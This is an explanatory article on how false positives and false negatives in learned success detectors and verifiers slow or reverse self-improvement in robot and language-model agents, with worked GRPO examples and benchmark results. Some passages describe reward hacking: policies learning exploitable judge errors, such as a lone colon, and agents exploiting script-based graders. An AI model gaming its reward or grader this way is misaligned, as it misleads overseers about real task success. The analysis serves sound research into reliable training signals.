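# How errors in learned success detectors limit self-improving agents

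## How an agent improves itself with a learned success detector

A self-improving agent is a machine-learning system that gets better at tasks by practising them and training on the results, with little or no human labelling. It may be a robot arm, a program that operates a computer, or a language model that solves mathematics problems. Under the definition in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), this loop of practice and training must run without people once it has started, though it may contain other models, including ones that judge the results. A success detector is a learned model that does this judging by deciding whether an attempt at a task succeeded. Papers on language models usually call it a verifier or a judge.

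Success detectors make mistakes, and an agent that trains on their judgments trains on those mistakes too. This raises three questions: how much of the possible improvement the mistakes prevent, why they cause two runs of the same training to produce agents of different quality, and how accurate a detector must be before practice helps.

### One round of practice

Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Improving Robots*, had a robot arm practise inserting a peg, using a soft toy as the peg. People first recorded 50 demonstrations of the insertion and 50 of the removal. The arm then worked mostly alone for 10 to 30 hours, and a person reset the scene about once an hour.

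Each round begins with the choice of a task. Here the robot alternates between two tasks. It puts the peg in, then takes it out and leaves it somewhere new to set up the next insertion. The choice matters more for a language model with thousands of problems to pick from. The policy, a neural network that turns camera images into movements, then attempts the task by controlling the arm for a fixed number of steps. A second network scores the images by how much they resemble the final frames of the human demonstrations, and training adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

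A policy that had only copied the demonstrations succeeded in 4% of 50 test trials. After practice, the success rate was 52%, and the arm had learned to retry an insertion until it worked. Both figures come from the best of several saved versions of each policy, so they slightly overstate performance. The scoring network in this experiment gave graded scores, so it was a reward model in the general sense. A success detector is a reward model whose score is only success or failure.

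Practice has become much faster since then. In *SymmGrid* (2026), a real robot arm learned a different peg-insertion task from a reward given only on completion, and reached a 100% success rate in as little as 16.6 minutes.

### Why the judge has to be a learned model

None of this needs a learned judge in a simulator, where the physics engine stores the peg's exact position and one line of code can compare it with the hole's. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of test is confined to simulation, because a real robot can only estimate the position from its sensors. On hardware, a person, a hand-written check or a learned model has to supply the rewards, as *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) notes.

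Hand-written checks work for some tasks. *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used only the gripper's position to judge whether a circuit board had been inserted. This assumes that the gripper holds the board rigidly, which is false if the board slips. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents write the check from a few minutes of example successes and failures. For pin insertion, the agents combined visual alignment, gripper height and estimated force. The resulting check is much sturdier, but it only works for that task, and each new task needs its own.

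A person can judge almost any attempt at a task, and that judgment serves as ground truth, meaning whether the attempt really succeeded. In *TacZero* (2026), where a vision-language model steers a robot arm, the experimenter looks at the peg and decides whether its lower end is near the bottom of the hole, regardless of what the model reports about its own progress. Human judgment is slow and expensive, however. Wan and colleagues surveyed roughly 150 ways of judging robots and found that, across all of them, a high score is less informative about the task as verdicts become cheaper, earlier and more frequent.

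The learned detector is a compromise between the two, and it takes little effort to build. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) typically steer the robot by hand for about five minutes to collect 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, then train a classifier on the camera images. The classifier is generally more than 95% accurate on evaluation data. A robot arm trained with such a classifier as the reward, and with a person correcting it during practice, learned in an hour and a half to insert a memory card into its slot every time, compared with 29% of the time for imitation alone.

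Success is easier to check when a language model does math or writes code, because a program can compare the answer with an answer key or run the code against tests. No such program exists for medicine or open-ended writing, so the judge is usually another language model.

### Two uses of a verdict

The simpler use is filtered imitation, which discards the attempts that the detector rejected and trains the policy to copy the rest. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) includes a version for a robot policy in simulation. The policy makes 30 attempts at a task, a filter keeps the successful ones, and further training makes the policy more likely to repeat what it did in them. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that several well-known methods for language models, including STaR and ReST, follow the same pattern.

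Copying one's own successes can look circular, since the policy could already produce them. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) contains a short derivation that explains why it helps. Write $R(\tau)$ for the verdict on an attempt $\tau$, with 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that made the attempts and $\pi$ the policy in training. Provided the old policy could in principle have made any attempt that the new one makes, the share of the new policy's attempts that would pass is

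$$P_{\text{pass}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)}\,R(\tau)\right].$$

For any positive number $u$, $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Putting the ratio of the two policies in place of $u$ gives

$$P_{\text{pass}}(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[R(\tau)\log \pi(\tau)\right] + \text{constant},$$

where the constant does not depend on $\pi$. The first term on the right is exactly what imitation of the accepted attempts maximises, so each round of copying raises a floor under the pass rate. The floor is tight while the new policy is still close to the old one and loosens as they move apart. In the original derivation $R$ marks a correct answer. With a detector in the loop it marks an accepted one, and the floor then lies under the rate of acceptance. Nothing in the argument concerns whether the peg is in the hole.

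*Agent Q* (2024) reports that filtered imitation tends to perform worse than reinforcement learning, particularly on reasoning tasks. One reason may be that filtered imitation discards failed attempts, so the agent can't learn from them.

Reinforcement learning uses the detector's verdict as a reward, so it can also learn from rejected attempts. The simplest algorithm for this is REINFORCE. The policy makes an attempt and receives a score, and the algorithm subtracts a baseline, often the average score. Training then makes every action in the attempt more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative, with larger differences producing larger changes. With scores of 0 and 1 and no baseline, rejected attempts don't change the policy, so REINFORCE becomes filtered imitation on fresh attempts.

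Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the DeepSeekMath paper, takes its baseline from the policy's other attempts at the same task. The policy makes $G$ attempts, the detector gives each a score $r_i$ of 0 or 1, and attempt $i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average of the group's scores and $s$ is their standard deviation. A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely, a negative one less likely. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) spells out the standard deviation as the population version, which divides by $G$, and the following example does the same.

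Suppose a robot makes eight attempts to insert a peg. Attempts 1, 2 and 3 succeed, but the detector accepts 1, 2 and 6. Accepted attempts score 1 and rejected attempts score 0, so the mean score is 3/8 = 0.375. Three scores are 0.625 above the mean and five are 0.375 below it, so the variance is (3 × 0.625² + 5 × 0.375²)/8 = 0.234 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Dividing each score's distance from the mean by the standard deviation gives each accepted attempt 0.625/0.484 = +1.29 and each rejected attempt −0.375/0.484 = −0.77.

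Attempt 6 failed but gets the same positive advantage as the two real insertions that the detector accepted. Attempt 3 was a real insertion that the detector rejected, so GRPO trains the policy away from it, whereas filtered imitation would only have discarded it. An error also changes the advantages of the other attempts in the group. If the detector had accepted attempt 3 as well, leaving attempt 6 as its only error, four of the eight attempts would have passed. The mean and standard deviation would both be 0.5, and every advantage would be +1 or −1. Each real insertion would then get an advantage of 1, compared with 1.29 under a perfect detector.

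An accepted attempt gets the largest advantage when it is the only one accepted in its group. If all eight attempts fail and the detector wrongly accepts one, that attempt receives an advantage of +2.65. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as a side effect of dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the answers in a group are right or nearly all are wrong. When all eight scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, concludes more generally that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers.

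### Counting the errors

A success detector produces a false positive when it accepts a failed attempt and a false negative when it rejects a successful one. In a nut-and-peg task in *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026), the robot could at first release the nut after a failed insertion without checking that it was seated. A detector that treated the open gripper as a sign of success would then produce a false positive.

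A confusion matrix compares the detector's verdicts with the ground truth. The one below is for a hypothetical detector judging 1,000 attempts by a policy that succeeds a fifth of the time.

| | Detector accepts | Detector rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeded | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Attempt failed | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the detector accepts, 180/200 = 0.90. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it accepts, 80/800 = 0.10. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded, 180/260 = 0.69. The detector judges 900 of the 1,000 attempts correctly, yet nearly a third of the attempts it passes on for imitation are failures. Precision is this low because failures outnumber successes four to one. If the policy succeeded half the time, the same two rates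 would give a precision of 0.90.

Youden's J is TPR minus FPR, here 0.80. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that accepts successes and failures at the same rate. A negative J means the detector accepts failures at a higher rate than successes.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for these numbers. A classifier that is 95% accurate makes 60 errors on test data with 200 successes and 1,000 failures, the mix that Luo, Xu and colleagues typically collect for training. If all 60 are false positives, J is 0.94 and precision is 0.77, but if all 60 are false negatives, J is 0.70 and precision is 1. A classifier that rejects everything would be 83% accurate on the same data.

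### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Two detectors with identical confusion matrices can have very different effects on training, because the matrix leaves out which attempts the detector gets wrong.

The chance of a random error depends only on whether the attempt succeeded. The clearest examples come from experiments in which researchers flip a fixed share of correct verdicts at random. A systematic error depends on some feature of the task or the attempt, so it recurs. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a text-comparing checker that may reject the answer "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". It will make the same error every time that pair comes up.

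An exploitable false positive is a systematic one that the policy can learn to produce. Gupta and Joshi note that some language-model judges approve a response that consists of only a colon. A policy that happens to write a lone colon is rewarded, so it learns to do so more often. A robot's detector might also wrongly accept failures whenever the peg is yellow. This error is systematic and gives the policy some undeserved reward, but the policy can't exploit it because it can't control the peg's color. The 80 false positives in the table above could be scattered at random, confined to yellow pegs, or all instances of one trick that the policy has just begun to discover.

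### When the task itself is badly specified

All these measures assume a definition of success, and a detector can apply that definition correctly even when the definition is wrong. Luo, Xu and colleagues count a memory card as inserted when it sits fully in the slot without triggering the lock, which makes it easy to pull out for the next attempt. This definition is sensible for practice, but even a perfect detector for it would accept cards that are not locked in place.

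*Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* (2026) scores separately whether the robot went to the side of the table named in the instruction and whether the peg went into a hole, and it counts a trial as a success only if both happened. A detector that checked only whether the peg went into a hole could do so perfectly and still reward the robot for using the wrong hole. In *ReSkill* (2026), a robot that improves its own programs succeeded in 176 of 202 late attempts at putting tools away. The robot passed every local check in 24 of the 26 failures, because the criteria for finishing each step left out requirements of the whole task.

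A better detector does not fix this problem. In a case Gupta and Joshi describe, a strong judge scored a language model's answers against a written list of criteria during training. Other judges without the list preferred the answers the model gave before this training on 78.4% of prompts.

To tell a detector error from a flawed definition of success, a designer can give a careful person the same attempts and the written definition. If the person and the detector disagree, the detector is probably at fault. If they agree but the result is still not what anyone wanted, the definition is probably at fault. The distinction depends on what the designer intended. A correct answer reached by faulty reasoning is a success if only the answer matters, but accepting it is a false positive if the reasoning matters too.

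## What errors success detectors make

Most success detectors make one kind of error more often than the other. Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, tend to accept failed robot attempts, and language models that grade written answers tend to accept wrong ones. When programs that compare an answer with an answer key make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. All three tendencies have exceptions, and error rates vary so widely between test sets that a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which test set it came from.

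### From one detector per task to one for all

*RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani et al., 2023) describes a robot agent that practised tasks such as lifting fruit and fitting gears onto pegs, then trained on its own recordings. Its success detectors received only camera images. The team collected human demonstrations and recordings of policies attempting the tasks, and crowd workers marked the point in each recording after which the task was complete, if there was one. A classifier then learned to distinguish images before that point from images after it. The robots used the classifier's output to decide when the scene needed a reset, and the training process used it to find successful recordings whose last image could serve as a picture of the goal.

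Bousmalis and colleagues counted successes by hand for their published success rates instead of relying on these classifiers. They also noticed that an older hand-written check for stacking blocks missed some clear successes because it required the arm to finish within a certain range of heights.

In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) turned success detection into a yes-or-no question about a video, such as whether the robot had inserted the medium gear, to avoid building a new classifier for every task. They fine-tuned Flamingo, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, to answer from eight frames taken one second apart. In the gear tasks, an attempt counted as a success if the model answered no for the first clip and yes for the last.

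The table compares the balanced accuracy of Flamingo with that of classifiers engineers designed for each setting. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of real successes accepted and the share of real failures rejected. It equals (1 + J)/2, so guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. Each range covers six gear tasks.

| Test | Specialised classifier | Fine-tuned Flamingo |
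|---|---|---|
| Gears, familiar camera and scene | 97.3–99.1% | 82.1–96.0% |
| Gears, new camera angle | 50.9–85.8% | 75.9–91.0% |
| Gears, extra objects in view | 71.8–93.8% | 82.4–96.1% |
| Simulated household, new episodes | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| Simulated household, new tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% |

The first row overstates both detectors' performance, because that test set contains every training episode and only 2,076 new ones. When the camera was moved, some of the specialised classifiers fell to chance level, while Flamingo lost less than 8 points on every task. Neither could judge unfamiliar tasks reliably. On first-person videos of people doing everyday jobs, Flamingo scored 99% on the training clips and 62% on new videos. Pretraining on varied images seems to help a detector much more when the scene looks different than when the task is new.

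### Robot detectors in 2026

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well newer models judge robots they were not developed for. It ran thirteen detectors on 2,197 recorded attempts from fourteen public sources. Of these attempts, 1,176 were failures, and three quarters of the failures were neither staged nor constructed. The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77 in balanced accuracy (equivalent to a J of 0.54), with 0.90 on one source and 0.60 on two others. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, so stronger models may do better.

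The thirteen detectors did worst on recordings of a person steering a robot arm to assemble small parts on a task board. They averaged 0.52, and none exceeded 0.60, so the best had a J of only 0.20.

Balanced accuracy does not show whether a detector errs more by accepting failures or by rejecting successes. One of the fourteen sources gives some indication because it contains 30 failures and no successes, and Gemini 3 Flash accepted 18 of them in one run and 13 in another. Navasardyan and colleagues also read the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B-it, the strongest open model they tested. The reasoning often mentioned the doubtful detail, but the model accepted the attempt anyway. In one case the reasoning left unresolved whether a toy was in a drawer or only at its mouth, and the model still answered that the robot had succeeded. They read only a small share of the errors and followed no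 fixed protocol, so "often" is an informed impression rather than a measured rate. The model's reasoning was longer on average for wrong answers (1,868 characters) than for right ones (1,464), so longer reasoning is not a sign of a better verdict.

Some detectors built to find robot failures have the opposite bias. RoboFAC-7B correctly labeled all 30 failures from one source, but it also labeled 28 of the 30 successes from that source as failures.

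*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) examined three reward models that give a robot graded scores throughout an attempt. It tested whether each model's total scores ranked attempts at the same task in the same order as human evaluators did. The models agreed with people on 72–77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, and on 52–62% for tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, where guessing would give 50%.

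Tian and colleagues conclude that the models systematically over-reward bad behaviour. The evidence comes from individual recordings. In one, the instruction was to lift a lid and put it down without hitting the bowl. The lid knocked into the bowl, but all three models' scores kept rising. The rankings alone cannot establish over-rewarding, because a model that scored every attempt too high could still rank them perfectly.

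A robot's own built-in checks can be even less reliable. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) simulated a two-armed robot with a success check that used only data from its joints. For each of two tasks, Bedi collected 500 attempts that the check had accepted and looked up the real outcome in the simulator. Of the accepted attempts, 47.6% of cube transfers (precision 0.52) and 31.8% of peg insertions (precision 0.68) had failed. The failures came from small random shifts of the object and changes in its friction, so larger or smaller disturbances would have given different rates.

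### Why contact is hard to see

A robot's camera usually shows the whole workspace, so only a few dozen pixels may show whether a peg is seated or a gripper has closed on an object. A peg that stops just short of the bottom looks almost the same as one that is fully inserted. The gripper may also hide the point of contact when the detector judges the outcome.

Extra camera views help only if the detector can combine them. In one attempt that Navasardyan and colleagues describe, the gripper never closed on a bunch of grapes. The grapes appeared to be between the jaws from one camera, but the other two showed them still on the table. Gemma received all three views and judged the attempt a success.

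Cropping the image improved accuracy only slightly, which suggests that the wide view is not the main problem. In an experiment with Gemini 3 Flash, the model first drew a box around the region that decides the outcome, without knowing the outcome, and then judged the cropped recording. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797 overall, but only from 0.567 to 0.591 on the assembly tasks. A majority vote of the three best detectors did not help on those tasks either, reaching just 0.55.

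Force sensors may offer better evidence of contact. Four of the fourteen sources recorded force or sound, but the detectors used neither. Joint movements are a weaker substitute. Bedi trained one detector on joint speeds and another on the object's position and visible size in the final camera image, and tested how many of the false successes each caught. The joint-speed detector caught 97% in the cube task and 65% in the peg task, while the image detector caught 99% and 94%. The joint-speed figures are optimistic because they depend on differences of around one part in a thousand, which a real robot's sensor noise would mask.

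A detector trained for a single task can be good at judging contact, even though general-purpose detectors are not yet. Bedi's image detector caught 94% of failed peg insertions, but it had trained on the same task in the same simulated scene and could find the object by its colour. The classifiers of Luo, Xu and colleagues, generally more than 95% accurate, also learned from the task and cameras on which they would be used. The thirteen detectors in the benchmark, by contrast, had to judge unfamiliar scenes, and results on assembly were near chance.

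Missing sensors only partly explain the errors. Tian and colleagues point out that people judge the same robot behaviour accurately without force or touch data.

### Why scarce failures favour acceptance

People collect most robot recordings for imitation, so they keep good demonstrations and discard failures. In RH20T, a large dataset, Navasardyan and colleagues could draw on 11,633 recordings of successes and 838 of failures, a ratio of about 14 to 1.

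Suppose that a detector trains on this mixture and then receives an ambiguous image $x$ of a kind that is five times as common among failures as among successes. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the attempt succeeded are

$$\frac{P(\text{success}\mid x)}{P(\text{failure}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid\text{success})}{P(x\mid\text{failure})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{failure})} = \frac{1}{5}\cdot 14 = 2.8.$$

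Although the image is evidence of failure, a detector that minimises its errors on the training data should accept it as a success, and would be right 74% of the time. For a new policy that fails nine times out of ten, the odds that the same image shows a success would be 1 to 45.

Giving failures more weight in training corrects this imbalance, but it can't add kinds of failure that are missing from the data. If every recording in which the arm carries a peg to the hole ends with the peg inserted, the approach predicts success just as accurately as the insertion does, and the detector may learn to detect either one. Uncertainty estimates have the same problem. A designer can't measure how often a detector accepts failures without failures to test it on.

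ReWind, one of the three reward models that Tian and colleagues examined, is trained on artificial failures, which its developers made by altering recordings of successful attempts. These don't reproduce the slips and near misses of a robot that reacts to its own mistakes.

Tian and colleagues tried real failures instead, using a reward model that prompts GPT-5. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved agreement with human rankings by about 8% on simple tasks. Adding a score for each moment of the failed attempt improved agreement by about 10% on the hardest tasks. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so it is unclear how much they would help with a new task.

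Training on more failure data can also make a detector too specialised. Navasardyan and colleagues compared five specialised failure detectors with the general models they were fine-tuned from. All five scored lower on average than the originals, though two of the gaps were tiny. One of them, Guardian, scored much higher than its original on the two data sources its developers had created (0.85 against 0.56 and 0.74 against 0.58), but lower on the other eleven (0.60 against 0.64). Many failure datasets consist of staged mistakes or edited successes, and a detector can learn to recognise traces of the editing. The scarcity of failure data is a good explanation for why detectors tend to accept too much, but the variety of that data probably matters as much as the quantity.

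### Rule checkers and language-model judges

In the mathematics studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, checkers that use fixed rules to compare the final answer with an answer key almost never accepted a wrong answer (precision was at least 0.99). However, they recognised only 86–93% of correct answers on average, and only 35–58% on general science questions. An audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct, usually rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

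A mathematics checker's settings can greatly affect how many correct answers it rejects. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the answer key.

Language models that judge answers accept more variation in how an answer is written, but are less reliable at judging whether it is correct. The first two rows of this table, from the survey, compare the two kinds of checker on the same set of mathematics problems. The third row is an exception to the pattern.

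| Checker | Test set | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Language-model verifier | MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Answers with artificial errors | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

The language-model verifier's J of 0.50 is close to the best robot detector's 0.54. Judges that grade against written criteria also wrongly accept more often than they wrongly reject. Measured against a panel of leading models, a weak judge of this kind produced 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives on medical criteria, and 19.8% false positives and 4.4% false negatives on scientific ones.

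Rule-based checks can also be biased towards acceptance. Unit tests run a program on a limited set of inputs, so they miss bugs that those inputs don't trigger. For MBPP, a set of programming problems, the original tests accepted 15.3% of samples that a larger set of tests rejected, although inspection showed that only about half of those samples were wrong. In another study, an attacker found a patch known to be incorrect that passed the tests on 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. When language models wrote repaired tests, the new tests were defective in 61.9% of cases and made the opposite error, rejecting the correct reference patch.

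Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model. The examples fit this conclusion well. Comparison with a key tests the form of an answer and fails when that form is unfamiliar. A test suite samples a program's behaviour, so it fails on behaviour outside the sample. The accuracy of the reference limits both kinds of checker, and 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, were wrong.

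For agents that use software tools, the survey found audits of the graders but no studies of training. Across 13 leading models, agents exploited script-based graders at rates from 0 to 22.3%. How reliable this kind of grader looks can therefore depend on the agent being graded.

### What a test score leaves out

A detector can score high accuracy by rejecting nearly every attempt if most attempts in the test set are failures. RoboFAC-7B had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures, so a detector that rejected every attempt would have scored almost as high.

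When most attempts succeed, a success detector can appear accurate by accepting everything. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small language models as judges of answers from two models, one of which was also a judge. The judges could compare each answer with the correct one. The best judge was right 89.55% of the time across eight benchmarks. On one of these, the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the two models answered 95.45% and 82.49% of the problems correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right about 89% of the time.

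An average over benchmarks also hides differences between subjects. The top judges scored 92–97% on mathematics and 76–80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When Laddha and colleagues let one judge reason at length before answering, its accuracy rose from 71% to 95% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

Balanced accuracy does not depend on the mixture of successes and failures, but it combines false positives and false negatives into one score. A detector that accepts 99% of successes and 45% of failures scores 0.77, and so does one that accepts 55% of successes and 1% of failures. If the policy succeeds in 10% of its attempts, the first detector has a precision of 0.20 and the second 0.86. Filtered imitation would therefore copy mostly failures with the first detector and mostly successes with the second.

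Errors also concentrate on particular tasks. One verifier in the survey, which had no answer key, rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. An agent trained on its verdicts would get less credit for solving the hardest problems than the easiest ones, even though it had more to learn from the hardest.

A more accurate success detector does not guarantee a better agent. Du and colleagues used filtered imitation to train two robot policies to insert the large gear. They filtered one policy's training data with the specialised classifier, which had a balanced accuracy of 99.1%, and the other's with Flamingo, which had 95.0%. The policies succeeded in 33% and 30% of 100 trials, respectively, a difference that chance could easily explain.

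Nearly all the error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected come from fixed sets of answers. A policy in training keeps producing new kinds of attempts, and a detector may be much less accurate on those than on its test set.

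## How random errors weaken the learning signal

A policy cannot exploit random errors. If a detector makes only random errors, at rates that stay fixed throughout training, it needs only to be more likely to accept a success than a failure for its verdicts to push the policy in the right direction on average. This push is weaker than a perfect detector's, and Youden's J measures how much of that strength remains.

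### The reward that remains

Write $r^*$ for the ground truth of an attempt, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $\tilde r$ for the detector's verdict. A success earns a reward of 1 with probability TPR, so its expected reward is TPR. The expected reward of a failure is FPR. One formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,r^* = \text{FPR} + J\,r^*.$$

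The errors add FPR to every attempt's expected reward and shrink the difference between a success and a failure from 1 to J.

The added FPR disappears when the training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward. If a fraction $b$ of attempts fail, the average expected reward is $\text{FPR} + J(1-b)$. Subtracting it leaves a success with $Jb$ and a failure with $-J(1-b)$. With a perfect detector these would be $b$ and $-(1-b)$, so random errors multiply the whole signal by $J$.

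The table shows this calculation for a policy that fails 60% of the time and a detector with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, so J is 0.7.

| | Perfect detector | TPR 0.9, FPR 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward of a success | 1 | 0.9 |
| Expected reward of a failure | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| Success minus average | +0.6 | +0.42 |
| Failure minus average | −0.4 | −0.28 |

These are averages over many attempts. One failure in five still scores 1 and pushes the policy the wrong way. Estimating the right direction as reliably as with a perfect detector takes roughly 2.1 times as many attempts.

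*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves a matching result for the update itself. In Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation, random errors multiply the reward's expected contribution to the update by exactly J. Ordinary GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the verdicts, which the errors change, so the factor becomes $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation under a perfect detector and $\tilde\sigma$ is the standard deviation under the real one.

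In the example this factor is 0.69, almost the same as J, but for a policy that fails 95% of the time, the same detector leaves 0.36 of the signal. With a perfect detector, GRPO strongly amplifies the rare successes on such a hard task. False positives raise the acceptance rate from 5% to 23.5% and nearly double the standard deviation, which removes most of the amplification. A detector with the same error rates on every task therefore slows GRPO most on the tasks that the policy rarely solves.

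Filtered imitation does not subtract an average, so the accepted failures stay in the training data. If the new policy copied the accepted attempts perfectly, its success rate would equal the detector's precision. One round would multiply the odds of success by TPR/FPR, here 4.5, and raise the success rate from 40% to 75%. This ratio is above 1 exactly when J is positive, so the sign of J again determines whether the policy improves or gets worse. The speed of the change, however, depends on the ratio of the two rates instead of their difference.

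### When errors slow learning and when they reverse it

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses this scaling to predict the course of a whole training run. Its model tracks $b$, the share of attempts at one task that fail. Under GRPO, the expected advantage of a success exceeds that of a failure by $J/\tilde\sigma$. This gap is 1.40 in the example above and would be 2.04 with a perfect detector.

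A single adjustable number $z$ sets the policy's tendency to fail, through $b = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Each update changes $z$ in proportion to $b(1-b)$ times the advantage gap, because the policy learns by comparing successes with failures and needs some of each. The change in $z$ then changes $b$ by a further factor of $b(1-b)$, because the curve that links them is flat near 0 and 1. Together these give

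$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma(b)}\,\big[b(1-b)\big]^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ counts updates.

As long as the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, everything on the right-hand side except J and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of J determines how the failure rate changes on average. If J is above 0, the failure rate falls towards zero. If J is 0, the verdicts have no effect on average, and the policy only drifts at random. If J is below 0, the failure rate rises until the policy always fails.

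As long as J is positive, its size therefore affects how fast the policy improves but not its final success rate. The right-hand side is zero only when the policy always succeeds or always fails, whatever the error rates. Rad and colleagues estimate that a policy trained with a detector whose J is 0.5 needs about twice as many steps to improve by the same amount as one trained with a perfect detector.

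The delay grows as the policy improves, though, so a single multiple understates it. With a perfect detector, the share of failures eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is the number of steps, but false negatives slow this to $1/t$. Cutting the last few failures to a tenth then takes ten times as many steps in total, compared with about 3.2 times under a perfect detector. This is again because of the standard deviation. Under a perfect detector, it shrinks towards zero as failures become rare, which amplifies the few that remain, but false negatives stop it from shrinking to zero.

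The prediction needs several assumptions:

- J has to be positive on every task, because the equation describes one task at a time. A detector with a high average J can still have a negative J on some tasks, and the model predicts that the policy gets worse at those.
- J has to stay positive as the policy changes. An exploitable false positive violates this, since the policy produces more of exactly those failures that the detector accepts.
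- The policy has to succeed occasionally at the start. If $b$ is 1, the equation gives no change at all, with or without errors.
- Training has to continue for as long as it takes, in small steps. Groups of limited size add random fluctuations around the predicted path.

Rad and colleagues also analyze a case with several correct and several incorrect ways to answer. The sign of J still determines the direction of learning. The correct method that was most common at the start eventually displaces the other correct methods, even with a perfect detector.

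### How a delay becomes a loss

Many training setups penalise the policy for moving away from the starting policy. This penalty pulls $b$ back towards its starting value, and the policy settles where that pull balances the push from the rewards. A smaller $J$ weakens this push, so the policy settles closer to where it began.

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors then strictly lower the final success rate, although it stays above the starting rate as long as J is positive. Apart from a small stabilising constant, their result says that

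$$\frac{1-b^*}{b^*} = \frac{1-b_0}{b_0}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{J}{\beta\,\tilde\sigma}\right),$$

where $b_0$ and $b^*$ are the shares of failures at the start and the end, $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, and $\tilde\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the verdicts at the end.

The proof does not quantify the loss, but the formula shows that it depends heavily on the penalty. With $\beta = 1$, a policy that starts with a 40% success rate settles at about 77% under the detector with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, compared with almost 100% under a perfect detector. With $\beta = 0.1$, it ends above 99.9% under either detector. A light penalty therefore makes the final success rates almost equal, at least in this idealised model.

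A fixed training budget has a similar effect, even without a penalty. If errors slow learning to 70% of its error-free speed, a run that stops after 1,000 steps ends roughly where an error-free run was after 700. The lost performance is small if the learning curve has flattened by then and large if it is still steep. Most experiments compare runs of equal length, so they measure this loss but can't show whether the noisy run would have caught up with more training.

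### Flipped verdicts in programming

Rad and colleagues tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model from Alibaba, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems and groups of eight attempts, with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Unit tests gave the true verdicts, and the team flipped the verdicts on randomly chosen individual attempts. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. The accuracies are first-attempt success rates on 594 other problems, on which Qwen2.5-3B scored about 12.8% before this training.

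| J | TPR | FPR | Accuracy after training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

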